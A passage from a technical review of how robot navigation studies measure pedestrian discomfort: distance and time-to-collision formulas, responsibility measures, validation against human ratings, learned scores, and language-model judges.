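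| Passing behind or overtaking | Less comfortable than in front or head-on | 0.5 to 1.3 points | Moderate |
| Sitting or standing | No difference found | None reported | Low |
| Height and overall size | People may keep larger robots further away | No effect on fear or discomfort found | Low |
| Arms stretched forward | People stop the robot sooner | 31 to 36 cm from its centre | High, but largely geometry |
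| Noise | Unclear | 29 of 41 people said it mattered | Low |
| Humanoid form | Possibly less comfortable, mainly behind people | 0.7 points behind | Low |
| Legs | Depends on behaviour and size | No reliable estimate | Low |
| Experience, attitudes and pets | Little or no effect in recent studies | Near zero | Low to moderate |
| Age | Mixed | Correlation of 0.13 | Low |
| Culture | Unknown | Not compared | Very low |

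These results don't establish a single safe distance. Comfort rises gradually with distance, so any cutoff is a judgment, and the Eindhoven researchers say they chose their score of 6 arbitrarily. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) found that the closest distance was not the main influence on comfort. A gap that suits a slow robot in front of someone may be too small for a fast one behind them.

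Stopping a robot at the average distance people choose also leaves many of them uncomfortable. Participants stopped Gao and colleagues' humanoid at an average of 62 to 66 centimetres when its arms were down, but a fifth stopped it at 88 centimetres or more. When its arms were out, a fifth stopped it at 1.47 metres or more. A distance that everybody likes may still be too short for the robot to brake in, so engineers have to calculate the braking distance separately, using the robot's speed, sensors and brakes.

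A team testing a delivery robot for office corridors could start with gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres, speeds of 0.8 and 1.6 metres per second, and approaches from the front and from behind. That makes 12 conditions, few enough for each person to try them all in random order. For each condition, the team should report the average comfort score and how many people scored below a threshold fixed in advance.

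## Calculating discomfort from recorded paths

Simulated people can't report discomfort, so teams that test robots among them have to estimate it from the recorded paths. Each formula assumes something about discomfort, usually that it increases as the robot gets closer. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) reviews 193 papers, more than 100 of which include quantitative evaluations of their robots. Most of the discomfort measures were still based on Hall's theory of distances.

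### One pass at two speeds

Suppose a robot drives along a straight 10-metre path past a person standing beside the midpoint, with 0.6 metres between their centres at the closest point. It makes one run at 0.5 metres per second and another at 2 metres per second. Song and colleagues' corridor experiment suggests that most people would be less comfortable with the faster run.

The simplest measure is the minimum distance, in metres:

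minimum distance = smallest value of |robot's position − person's position| during the run

It is 0.6 metres for both runs. The formula assumes that only the closest moment matters, and that the robot's speed and direction don't.

The intrusion ratio also takes duration into account. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, define it as

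intrusion ratio = time with the nearest person closer than the threshold ÷ total time

The suggested threshold is 1.2 metres between the centres of the robot and the person. The ratio has no unit. It counts every moment inside the threshold as equally bad and every moment outside it as harmless.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the robot enters the person's 1.2-metre personal space when it is √(1.2² − 0.6²) = 1.04 metres short of being level with them, and leaves it 1.04 metres after passing. It travels 2.08 metres inside that space, which takes 4.2 seconds at 0.5 metres per second and 1.0 second at 2 metres per second. A team that ranked the runs by time in personal space would therefore choose the fast one.

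Dividing by the duration of the run removes this advantage but also removes any effect of speed. The slow run lasts 20 seconds and the fast one 5, so the intrusion ratio is 21 per cent for both. Using more zones doesn't restore the effect. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) calculates the share of time in each of Hall's four zones, which here is 21 per cent personal, 50 per cent social and 29 per cent public at either speed. Wang and colleagues measure speed separately, as the share of the run above 1.5 metres per second, which is zero for the slow run and 100 per cent for the fast one.

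### Adding speed: time to collision

Time to collision, in seconds, combines distance and speed. The inputs are the positions, velocities and sizes of the robot and the person, whom the software usually treats as circles. It looks for the earliest time t at which the circles would touch if neither changed speed or direction:

|d + vt| = R

Here d is the person's position relative to the robot, v is their relative velocity, and R is the sum of the two radii. *A Study in Zucker* (2023), which compared small service robots' effects on people walking, uses the same inputs. For a head-on approach the equation simplifies to

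time to collision = (distance between centres − R) ÷ closing speed

Suppose the robot drives straight at the standing person and swerves when their centres are 2 metres apart. If R is 0.5 metres, the time to collision just before the swerve is 3.0 seconds at 0.5 metres per second and 0.75 seconds at 2 metres per second. The minimum distance could be the same in both runs, but the person facing the faster robot has a quarter of the time to react. In Song and colleagues' experiment, people stepped aside from the fastest robots about 1.5 seconds before a collision would have occurred, so many would have moved before the faster robot here swerved.

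For the original pass, however, time to collision is undefined, because the circles would miss each other by 10 centimetres at either speed. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, consider the measure too restrictive for this reason. If a team records "no collision predicted" as a perfect score, a robot that repeatedly passes very close to people can still score well.

Projected time to collision avoids the problem by ignoring whether the robot and person would actually touch. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* defines it as the distance between them divided by how fast that distance is shrinking:

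projected time = |d|² ÷ (d · u)

In this version, d points from the person to the robot, and u is the person's velocity minus the robot's. When the robot in the example is x metres short of being level with the person, the projected time is (x² + 0.6²) ÷ (x × speed). Its minimum is 1.2 ÷ speed, reached when x is 0.6 metres. This gives 2.4 seconds for the slow run and 0.6 seconds for the fast one, so this version does separate them in the expected order.

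For any straight pass, this minimum is twice the sideways distance divided by the speed. The formula therefore assumes that doubling the sideways distance makes up for doubling the speed, but the geometry doesn't show that people feel that way. The formula also stops working at the moment of passing, when the distance stops shrinking and the projected time becomes infinite. If a robot follows one metre behind a woman at her walking speed, the projected time is infinite throughout, so distance measures are still needed for such cases.

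### Turning distance into a curve or a force

A threshold treats 1.19 metres as an intrusion and 1.21 metres as none. The Social Individual Index, which Truong and Ngo developed, replaces that cliff with a gradual slope. In its simplest form it is a bell curve:

index = exp(−d² ÷ 2s²)

The only inputs are the distance d between robot and person and the width s of the curve, both in metres. The index has no unit and ranges from almost 0, when the robot is far away, to 1, when the two positions coincide. With s at 0.45 metres, the formula reproduces the values in Wenzel and Probst's simulations, and the index in the example peaks at 0.41 at both speeds. With s at 0.6 metres, the same pass peaks at 0.61, so a published index is hard to interpret without its width. This version assumes that people mind a robot behind them as much as one in front, which Neggers and colleagues' results contradict.

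Social work starts from the social force model, a model of walking in which goals attract people, and obstacles and other people repel them. The total force on a walker is

total force = pull towards the goal + push from each person + push from each wall

In the basic version that *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment* describes, the push from a person is

push = a × exp(−d ÷ b)

where a sets its strength and b how far it reaches. The robot in that experiment used a strength of 183.5 newtons and a range of 1.9 metres, which gives a push of 134 newtons at 0.6 metres and 98 newtons at 1.2 metres. Nobody feels these newtons. They are settings that make the robot turn and slow down at sensible distances.

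Trepella and colleagues add up such forces over a run:

social work = forces on the robot + forces from the robot on each person within 5 metres

Social work is a sum of imaginary forces over time steps, unlike work in physics, which is force multiplied by distance. The calculation uses positions, speeds and directions, and it assumes that a strong imaginary push means a large disturbance to the person's intended path. The forces on the robot include the push from walls and other obstacles, so a robot in a narrow corridor accumulates social work even if the building is empty. Recording twice as often roughly doubles the total unless the software multiplies each force by the length of the time step.

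If the push depends only on distance, the slow run in the example gets four times as much social work as the fast one because it lasts four times as long. Trepella and colleagues report social work per second as well as in total, which removes the penalty for taking longer but again gives the two runs equal scores. A push that also depends on speed could give them different scores.

### Costs called "fear" and "panic"

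Some path measures are named after emotions. *Towards Benchmarking Human-Aware Social Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Favier and Alami, 2023) proposes costs called "fear" and "panic", which are calculated from movement, not from emotions that anyone reported or a sensor detected. Two people who stood in the same place and moved in the same way while the robot passed would get the same "fear" cost, even if one was terrified and the other delighted.

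Names such as "panic cost" are reasonable as hypotheses about which movements frighten people, but readers who see that a new planner "reduced panic by 30 per cent" will probably imagine calmer pedestrians. It is clearer to report that the calculated panic cost fell, include the equation, and state whether anyone has compared the cost with people's ratings.

### Counting turns

Cumulative heading change is the total angle through which the robot turns, in radians:

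heading change = sum of |heading now − heading one step earlier|

This measure uses the robot's heading at each time step. Researchers use it assuming that a robot that keeps turning looks erratic or is hard to predict. Unlike the path irregularity described earlier, it is normally calculated for the robot and is not divided by the distance travelled.

A robot that turns 15 degrees outwards to give someone room, 30 degrees back and then 15 degrees to straighten out has turned 60 degrees in total, or 1.05 radians. The robot in the example doesn't turn to give the person extra room, so it scores zero, the best possible score. A low total is therefore good only if the robot had no reason to turn.

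Small errors can also dominate the result. If each heading reading has a random error of 1 degree and the software takes ten readings a second, the slow run appears to contain about 3.9 radians of turning, although the robot went straight. The fast run appears to contain only about 1 radian because it has a quarter as many readings.

### Who got out of the way?

A robot can score well on any of the measures so far because people moved out of its way. If a person sees a robot coming and walks around it, the distance between them stays large and the time to collision stays long, whatever the robot did.

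Wenzel and Probst demonstrated this with two simulated agents, a robot and a person, who started 20 metres apart and had to swap places. In different runs, neither made way, only one did, or both did. These are some of the results:

| Who made way | Passing distance | Share of time in personal space | Minimum time to collision | Responsibility (robot / person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 m | 12% | 0 s | 0 / 0 |
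| Only the person | 1.18 m | 11% | 3.63 s | 0 / 1 |
| Only the robot | 1.18 m | 11% | 3.63 s | 1 / 0 |
| Both | 1.54 m | 10% | 4.79 s | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The distance and time measures were the same whether the person or the robot did all the avoiding. Measures of smoothness were misleading because the robot scored as smoother when it didn't give way. Its maximum jerk, meaning how abruptly its acceleration changed, was zero when it drove straight on and 0.88 when it moved aside.

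The last column is Wenzel and Probst's responsibility measure. It starts with how far apart the two would pass if both kept their present speed and direction:

predicted passing distance = |d × v| ÷ |v|

The cross is the vector cross product, and d and v are relative position and velocity, as before. The software converts this distance into a conflict potential, which has no unit:

conflict potential = 1 − predicted passing distance ÷ sum of the radii (or 0 if that is negative)

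The potential is 1 if the two agents are on a direct collision course and 0 if they would just miss. At each time step, the software also calculates what the potential would have been if one agent had kept its previous velocity. The difference is how much that agent's change of velocity raised or lowered the conflict. An agent's responsibility is the sum of its reductions divided by the initial potential.

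Suppose a woman and a robot, each with a radius of 0.5 metres, are on a direct collision course. She steps aside so that their centres would pass 0.4 metres apart, and the potential drops from 1 to 0.6. The robot then turns so that their centres would pass 1 metre apart, and the potential drops to zero. Her responsibility is 0.4 and the robot's is 0.6.

This formula treats two people walking towards each other from 100 metres away as already in full conflict, though neither has any reason to react. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) corrects this by counting only the last 12 seconds before the closest encounter and giving later moments more weight. It also assigns any conflict that nobody resolved to "time", and adds a measure called engagement for movements that make a conflict worse.

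Engagement is useful when people seek the robot out. *HuNavSim* (2023), a simulator of people reacting to robots, includes "curious" and "threatening" pedestrians who walk up to the robot and greatly change its scores. A child who runs at a delivery robot can likewise give it a very poor score for minimum distance. When Probst and colleagues simulated a person chasing a robot, the person's engagement was 90 per cent, from which an analyst could conclude that the robot was not to blame.

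They also sent three kinds of robot through a simulated crowd of 20 people in a space 10 metres square. When the robot ignored everyone, the people's median share of the responsibility was about 99 per cent. The robot's median share was 3 per cent when it could detect people only within 1 metre, and 33 per cent when it followed the social force model. But the robot using the social force model also made conflicts worse more often, because swerving away from one person can mean turning towards another.

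The responsibility measure comes closer than the other path measures to counting intrusions on people's paths, including those that people forget. But it doesn't show whether people minded, as Stratton and colleagues' comparison of Michigan and Toulouse illustrates. Splitting responsibility equally also isn't always fair. Probst and colleagues point out that someone whom a robot overtakes from behind should have none.

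The method assumes that without the robot, people would have kept walking in a straight line at the same speed. If a shopper turns into an aisle to fetch milk just as a robot approaches, the method counts her turn as avoiding the robot. Probst and colleagues tested the measure only in simulation, so it is still unknown what share of the avoidance people would expect from a robot.

### The same pass, different scores

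Small choices in the calculation can matter more than the choice of robot. The intrusion ratio for the pass at 0.6 metres varies as follows, still with combined radii of 0.5 metres:

| Threshold | Distance measured between | Length of run | Intrusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Centres | 10 m | 0% |
| 1.2 m | Centres | 10 m | 21% |
| 1.5 m | Centres | 10 m | 27% |
| 1.2 m | Edges | 10 m | 32% |
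| 1.2 m | Centres | 50 m | 4% |

All of these are calculated correctly. *Curiosity-based Robot Navigation under Uncertainty in Crowded Environments* (2021), for instance, uses the 1.5-metre threshold. The last row shows how easily a team could improve its score by starting the robot further down an empty corridor.

Projected time to collision is even more sensitive to how the team measures distance. Measuring from edge to edge reduces the minimum from 2.4 to 0.8 seconds for the slow run and from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds for the fast one. Responsibility depends on the radii. Probst and colleagues simulated a robot overtaking a slower walker, and the robot resolved the whole conflict with radii of 0.5 metres. When they enlarged the radii to 1 metre to represent personal space, the robot resolved 64 per cent of the conflict and the other 36 per cent went unresolved.

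Tracking errors affect the measures differently. If the tracker places the person 10 centimetres too close to the robot's path, the minimum distance is wrong by 10 centimetres, but the intrusion ratio only rises from 21 to 22 per cent. Random errors are more misleading, because the minimum distance usually comes from a reading whose error makes the person seem too close. With ten readings a second and a typical error of 10 centimetres in each, the slow run would usually show a minimum distance of about 0.46 metres and the fast run about 0.53 metres, although the true minimum was 0.60 metres in both. The slow robot seems to pass closer because it spends longer near the person, so there are more readings and a greater chance that one has a large error.

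Differences of a few centimetres can matter to people. In *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026), one planner moved the robot sideways by an average of 0.36 metres and another by 0.31, and pedestrians' ratings suggested that they noticed the extra 5 centimetres. In a single run, a tracker with errors of 10 centimetres could hide such a difference or make one appear where none existed.

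Position errors affect speeds most. If the software calculates a person's speed from two positions recorded a tenth of a second apart, each with a typical error of 10 centimetres, the speed has a typical error of 1.4 metres per second, about as fast as people walk. The team has to smooth the speeds before calculating any kind of time to collision, but too much smoothing will erase the sudden lunge that frightened someone. The team can also include the uncertainty in the score, as Karwowski does in a thesis on measures that use the robot's own sensors.

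When the robot passes more than one person, the team also has to decide how to combine the results. If it passes one person at 0.6 metres and nine others at 3 metres, the average passing distance is 2.76 metres, which looks comfortable despite the close pass. Wang and colleagues' formula for the intrusion ratio counts only the nearest person at each moment, so spending 4 seconds within 1.2 metres of five people gives the same result as spending 4 seconds that close to one person. Adding up each person's time would instead give 20 person-seconds for the five and 4 for the one. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) includes three variants of the intrusion ratio, which match people's ratings to different degrees.

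Groups need separate treatment because the personal space measure can miss a robot passing between people who are together but standing apart, such as the parent and child described earlier. Wang and colleagues argue that the measure largely covers groups, since members usually stand too close together for a robot to pass between them without intruding on someone. This is true of tight groups, such as friends chatting in a circle.

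### A minimum set of measures

Planners tend to do well on whatever their designers built into them. *HuNavSim* notes that planners with distance limits should be expected to score well on distance. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment*, the planners that used projected time to collision also had the best minimum projected times, but they took sharper turns. A fair comparison therefore includes measures that the planner was not designed to improve. These five cover distance, duration, speed, urgency and who gave way:

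| Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|
| Minimum distance to each person | Centres or edges, sizes of robot and person, tracking error |
| Time within a set distance of each person, in seconds and as a share of the run | Threshold, where the run starts and ends, how simultaneous intrusions count |
| Robot's average and highest speed within 5 metres of a person | Whether the period ends when the robot draws level |
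| Minimum projected time to collision in each encounter | Centres or edges, how the software smooths speeds, how it treats infinite values |
| Responsibility of robot and person | Radii, time window, how the person is assumed to walk otherwise |

Heading changes and social work are better used to find out why a planner scored badly, since walls, recording rates and polite swerves can all raise them. For each of the five measures, the team should publish the average, the worst encounter and the distribution across encounters. If it also publishes the recorded paths, a hospital that cares about a gap of 0.5 metres can recalculate results the team reported for 1.2 metres.

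## Checking calculated scores against people's ratings

Every path measure is based on a guess about what bothers people. Even a precise record of how long a robot spent within 1.2 metres of someone doesn't show whether that person minded. Teams can check this by comparing the measure with people's ratings, but few do. *RESONATE* (2026), which describes a testbed for service robots, uses cumulative heading change and the share of time in each of Hall's zones, but calls the choice of measures "still an open research problem".

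### How to validate a path measure

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether minimum distance predicts discomfort with its supply robot. It should record the robot's path and collect ratings in the same encounters, which should vary about as much as they do on an ordinary day. Minimum distance can't correlate with the ratings if the robot always passes at exactly 80 centimetres, and almost any measure will seem to predict discomfort if half the runs end in a collision.

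The hospital can then calculate how closely the measure and the ratings agree. Pearson's correlation shows how well they fit a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation shows how well they rank the encounters in the same order. Both run from −1 to 1. Comfort rises steeply with distance and then levels off, so rank correlation is usually the better choice. A measure that goes up when things get worse, such as the time a robot spends in someone's personal space, should have a negative correlation with comfort.

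Even a perfect measure wouldn't have a correlation of 1 with people's ratings, because ratings contain chance errors. If the ratings have reliability r, the highest correlation to expect is √r, which is 0.71 for a single question with a reliability of 0.5.

More encounters give a more precise estimate of the correlation. If the hospital finds a correlation of 0.4 in 24 encounters, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.69. With 120 encounters, it runs from 0.24 to 0.54. These figures assume that each encounter involves a different person.

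If the hospital uses the data to choose a threshold, such as "uncomfortable below 70 centimetres", it has to test that threshold on new data, because a threshold chosen to fit one set of encounters will fit that set better than the next. The new data should come from different people, so that one person's habit of giving high ratings doesn't affect both sets.

Finally, the hospital should compare the result with a trivial guess. If 80 per cent of people are comfortable, always guessing "comfortable" is right 80 per cent of the time without using any information about the robot. A predictor that is right 82 per cent of the time is only slightly better. For ratings on a continuous scale, the trivial guess is the average rating.

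### Twenty-four runs seen from above

Trepella and colleagues compared eleven common measures with people's ratings of real runs. A wheeled robot moved at up to 0.6 metres per second among people in a 4 by 5 metre laboratory area. It made three runs, with different planner settings, in each of eight situations, including passing, overtaking, crossing, a blind turn and a "curious person" who followed the robot and got in its way.

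Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched animations of the 24 runs from above. They rated each run from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how well the robot adjusted in advance to avoid collisions. The eleven measures were:

- time to goal, path length, average speed and cumulative heading change
- social work, both in total and per second
- average minimum distance to the closest person
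- the share of time in each of Hall's four zones

The researchers sorted the runs into groups twice, once by the ratings and once by the measures, to see whether the groups matched. They used K-means, which groups items with similar values. Two groups fit the ratings better than three.

To compare the groupings, they used the adjusted Rand index. It considers every possible pair of runs, 276 in this case, and counts how often the two groupings agree about whether the pair belongs together. It then corrects for luck:

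adjusted Rand index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

The index is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than random groupings would. With all eleven measures, it was −0.04, so the groups based on the measures matched the groups based on the ratings no better than chance.

How the researchers scaled the data may explain part of this. For each measure, they gave the best of the three runs in a situation a score of 1 and scored the other two relative to it, but they only divided the ratings by 5. If people disliked all three runs round the blind turn, all three would get low ratings, but on each measure, the best of them would still score 1. The result therefore doesn't prove that the measures are useless.

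Trepella and colleagues next tried all 2,047 possible combinations of the measures. The best one combined average speed, social work per second, average minimum distance, and the shares of time spent in intimate and personal space, and it reached an index of 0.54. If the groups were roughly equal in size, 0.54 means that about 21 of the 24 runs were in matching groups.

This result is less impressive than it would be for a combination chosen in advance, because the researchers picked the combination with the highest index on these same 24 runs. If coin tosses decided each run's group, one set of 24 tosses would match the human grouping this well about once in 3,600 attempts, but the best of 2,047 independent sets would do so about 43 per cent of the time. The real combinations overlap, so they amount to fewer separate attempts, and luck is a less likely explanation than the 43 per cent figure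 suggests. Even so, only new runs can show whether the five measures work together.

The researchers also compared each measure with each rating separately. The strongest correlations involved average minimum distance, the shares of time in intimate and social space, time to goal, and average speed. Distance and Hall's zones correlated with ratings of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and avoiding collisions in advance. Speed correlated only with the rating for avoiding collisions in advance.

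Social work was not among the strongly correlated measures, and the researchers considered it too noisy to be reliable. Yet the best combination includes social work per second, which is another reason to suspect that the combination's result is partly due to chance. Cumulative heading change is usually used to measure smoothness, but only time to goal correlated consistently with it.

Eleven measures and four ratings make 44 comparisons, of which about two would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. The researchers required each correlation to pass two tests, but both tests compare rank orders, so a correlation that passes one by chance is likely to pass the other. Having 70 raters makes the average rating of each run more precise, but it doesn't solve this problem because there are still only 24 runs.

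The view from above may also inflate the agreement between the measures and people's ratings, because it makes the distances and speeds used in the formulas easy to see. Agrawal and colleagues found that people on the ground can judge the same path differently. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that their raters did not share a space with the robot, and they recommend the measures for preliminary screening and surveys for final validation.

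### One more correct answer out of 145

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu got their ratings from people who had just met the robot. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, they compared the 32 volunteers' comfort ratings after each pass with six motion variables. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones:

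| Motion variable | Distance correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum projected time to collision | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | below 0.011 |
| Robot's speed | 0.214 | below 0.001 |
| Distance at the minimum projected time | 0.196 | 0.033 |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 |

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they were calculated as if the passes were independent, although each person made about five. This matters most for speed, where the comparison is between two groups of 16 people.

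Sideways distance surprisingly had no significant effect, even though comfort clearly rose with passing distance in the Eindhoven experiments. The researchers set the distance in those experiments, whereas here it depended on how the walker and the robot's hidden driver moved. If the driver left more room for people who looked nervous, their nervousness could have partly cancelled out the effect of the extra room on comfort.

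Jafari and colleagues then combined all six variables into a predictor. They divided each variable into ranges and gave each range 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on how comfortable people had been in it. For example, the slower speed earned 2 points and the faster speed none. The predictor answers "comfortable" if a pass earns at least 4 of the 12 possible points. The researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as comfortable, so the "uncomfortable" passes include those that people rated 3, the middle of the scale. The results for the 145 passes with complete data were:

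| | Person comfortable | Person uncomfortable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted comfortable | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| Predicted uncomfortable | 31 | 32 | 63 |
| Total | 95 | 50 | 145 |

The predictor was correct for 96 passes (64 + 32), an accuracy of 66.2 per cent. Always answering "comfortable" would have been correct for 95, or 65.5 per cent, so using all six variables added one correct answer.

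Accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, so it helps to calculate three more figures from the table:

- Precision, the share of "comfortable" predictions that were right, is 64 ÷ 82 = 78 per cent.
- Recall, the share of comfortable passes that the predictor identified, is 64 ÷ 95 = 67 per cent.
- Specificity, the share of uncomfortable passes that it identified, is 32 ÷ 50 = 64 per cent.

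The published values are instead 67 per cent for precision, 78 for recall and 51 for specificity. The researchers seem to have read the table the wrong way round. Precision and recall are swapped, and the 51 per cent is the share of "uncomfortable" predictions that were right (32 ÷ 63). The recalculated values are the right ones to use when comparing this predictor with others. The published F1 score of 0.72 is still correct, because swapping precision and recall does not change F1, but always predicting "comfortable" would score 0.79.

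The predictor still provides some information about comfort. It identified 32 of the 50 uncomfortable passes, with 31 false alarms, whereas always answering "comfortable" would miss all 50. Averaging its success rates on comfortable and uncomfortable passes gives 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always answering "comfortable". By the same calculation, a predictor based only on minimum distance scores 60 per cent and one based only on projected time to collision scores 57 per cent. Projected time correlated most strongly with comfort but was the weakest predictor, possibly because the researchers chose its cutoff of 0.7 seconds by eye.

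The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 3.67. When the predictor predicted "comfortable", the odds that the person really was comfortable were 64 to 18, or 3.56. When it predicted "uncomfortable", they were 31 to 32, or 0.97, and dividing the first odds by the second gives the ratio. The probability of comfort was 78 per cent in the first case and 49 per cent in the second, so comfort was 1.6 times as likely, not 3.67 times.

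The researchers acknowledge that all of these figures come from the same passes they used to assign the points. The predictor would probably do worse with new people, and its lead of one pass could easily disappear.

### Learning the score from ratings

Researchers can train a program to reproduce people's ratings instead of devising a formula and then checking it. SocNav1 did this for still scenes containing a robot, people and objects. SocNav2 added short periods of movement and the robot's goal. Neither scored a whole run or took account of the robot's task.

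In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues describe SN26, which does both. They started with 182 real runs and 4,245 simulated ones, and made more versions by removing walls. Some of the simulated runs are deliberately bad, because it would be unethical to drive a real robot into people to get examples.

People watched an overhead video of each run, shown with a short description of the robot's task. They then rated the run on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"). Each survey also included 15 control runs that everyone was asked to rate, five of them twice.

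Of the 49 people who took part, 34 rated all the control runs. The researchers rejected eight of them for contradicting themselves and six for differing too much from the average opinion. That left 22 people, so two presumably failed both tests. Their ratings cover 4,402 runs, about 200 per person.

The network at the centre of SN26 is a gated recurrent unit, which reads a run one step at a time and keeps a running summary. A smaller network turns the final summary into a score from 0 to 1. At each step, the inputs include:

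- the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to its goal
- its distance from the nearest person, object and wall
- how many people are within 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres
- any collisions, and whether the robot has reached its goal
- time to collision and the calculated "fear" and "panic" costs

The researchers represented the task as ten numbers. To get them, they gave a description of the task to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked it to rate the task from 0 to 100 on properties such as urgency, risk and how far the robot should keep from people.

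Taking the robot's task into account changes SN26's scores in sensible ways. In simulated tests, SN26 gave scores close to zero to a robot that looked for a fire extinguisher at 0.2 metres per second. It gave lower scores to a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus when the robot moved fast or passed close to people. But the task made little difference to overall accuracy. SN26's average error on test runs was 0.160 on the scale from 0 to 1, and it never rose above 0.165 when the researchers removed any one group of task inputs.

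The researchers tested SN26 on 211 runs that they had kept out of training, and compared it with a range of formulas. These are some of the rank correlations with people's ratings:

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.68 |
| Intrusion ratio at 0.4 m | −0.42 |
| Intrusion ratio at 0.6 m | −0.34 |
| Intrusion ratio at 0.8 m | −0.25 |
| Minimum distance to a person | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.37 |
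| Minimum time to collision | 0.31 |
| Calculated "fear" | −0.30 |
| Calculated "panic" | −0.16 |
| Cumulative heading change | 0.04 |

The intrusion ratio matched people's ratings less well as the threshold grew. The researchers didn't test the common threshold of 1.2 metres, but this trend is a reason to be cautious about it. The Pearson correlation between minimum distance and people's ratings was only 0.01. The type of correlation matters here because a few very large distances, perhaps from nearly empty rooms, could have spoiled the straight-line fit without much affecting the rank order.

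SN26 does better than always guessing the average rating. Its mean squared error was 0.046, and from its Pearson correlation of 0.80 we can estimate that guessing the average would have given about 0.12.

The comparison with the formulas is less fair, because it compares each formula alone with a network that receives many of the same quantities at once. A simple weighted sum of those quantities would be a better comparison. Much of SN26's success may also come from detecting collisions and failures to reach the goal. Removing the information about either one raised the average error to 0.190. Anyone comparing two competent robots needs to know how well SN26 ranks runs without these problems, but the researchers don't report that separately.

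SN26's other limits come from the ratings. Raters who look down on a small room can see the robot coming, and it isn't approaching them. None of the inputs directly records which way a person is facing, so SN26 may have trouble distinguishing a robot that passes in front of someone from one that comes up behind them, which was the problem in Macau.

Twenty-two people is also a very small sample of the public. The researchers kept altered versions of the same run together when they divided the data, but they don't mention separating raters, so the network was probably tested on people whose ratings it had also been trained on. Rejecting the raters who disagreed with the majority makes the data more consistent, but some of them may have been more frightened of robots than the others, and a score for fear would need their ratings.

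Raters used the slider to judge how good the run was overall. They could reasonably give 0.8 to a robot that startled someone on its way to a fire, so a high score doesn't mean that nobody was frightened.

### Asking a language model

A language model could judge thousands of runs overnight, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could judge them from video. Researchers have mostly tested such models on questions other than discomfort.

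In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people looked at pictures with three or four possible paths drawn on them and chose the one they would take. A vision-language model made the same choice 12 times per picture. In most of the pictures, the model's two most frequent choices matched the main human choices. But two paths picked at random would include the most popular one half the time when there are four paths and two thirds of the time when there are three, so a match in most pictures is not enough to show that the model did better than guessing. The participants were also choosing where they would walk, rather than rating how they would feel if a robot took that path towards them.

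People don't always agree with one another. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) compares how models and people answer questions about navigation scenes. On its main measure of agreement, an average person scored 0.60 and the best possible answers scored 0.74. A model judge's score should be compared with figures like these instead of with 1.

Video may be a poor way to give a model the information it needs, such as whether a robot passed someone at 40 centimetres or at 60. *RoboWorM* (2026) compared vision-language models with human raters of computer-generated robot videos and found that the models struggled with fine details of space and time.

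Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model tracked positions as text. *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on 404 encounters from an expanded version of the campus test described earlier, in which 69 passers-by followed a real guide robot. Given eight seconds of positions and some examples of other people's ratings, the model predicted whether a person had rated the robot high or low.

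Half of the test ratings were high and half were low, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With 64 examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about 72 per cent of the time for competence, 70 for surprise and 67 for clear intentions. A random forest trained on the same examples was right 66, 69 and 61 per cent of the time. When the prompt also contained four earlier ratings by the same person, Gemini's accuracy rose to 79, 76 and 75 per cent. This suggests that part of the difficulty is individual taste, which nobody can work out from the robot's path.

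These results are sound within their limits, but less precise than they look. The published standard errors are about 1 percentage point because the researchers repeated the test 25 times, changing the examples in the prompt but keeping the same people. With at most 28 people and two ratings each, a result of 72 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The researchers also left out neutral ratings, which are probably the hardest to predict.

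More training data helps only up to a point. In *STARS*, Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026) trained a more elaborate network on thousands of encounters from the virtual warehouse described earlier. Its F1 scores were 0.80 for competence, 0.74 for surprise and 0.73 for clear intentions, compared with 0.80, 0.72 and 0.70 for an ordinary neural network. Human onlookers scored 0.69, 0.64 and 0.69 on a similar task in the original warehouse study by Zhang and colleagues. Programs may therefore already be better than onlookers at telling good ratings from bad, at least when the robot's mistakes are as obvious as spinning on the spot.

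None of these experiments covered discomfort or fear, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave discomfort and safety to future work. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models standing in for people were biased towards positive answers, sensitive to prompt wording and poor at predicting individuals. A model with a positive bias will tend to miss when someone is frightened. Newer models than Gemini 2.0 Flash may well do better, and a team that already has a few hundred ratings of its own robot can test one in an afternoon.

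### Which score to use for what

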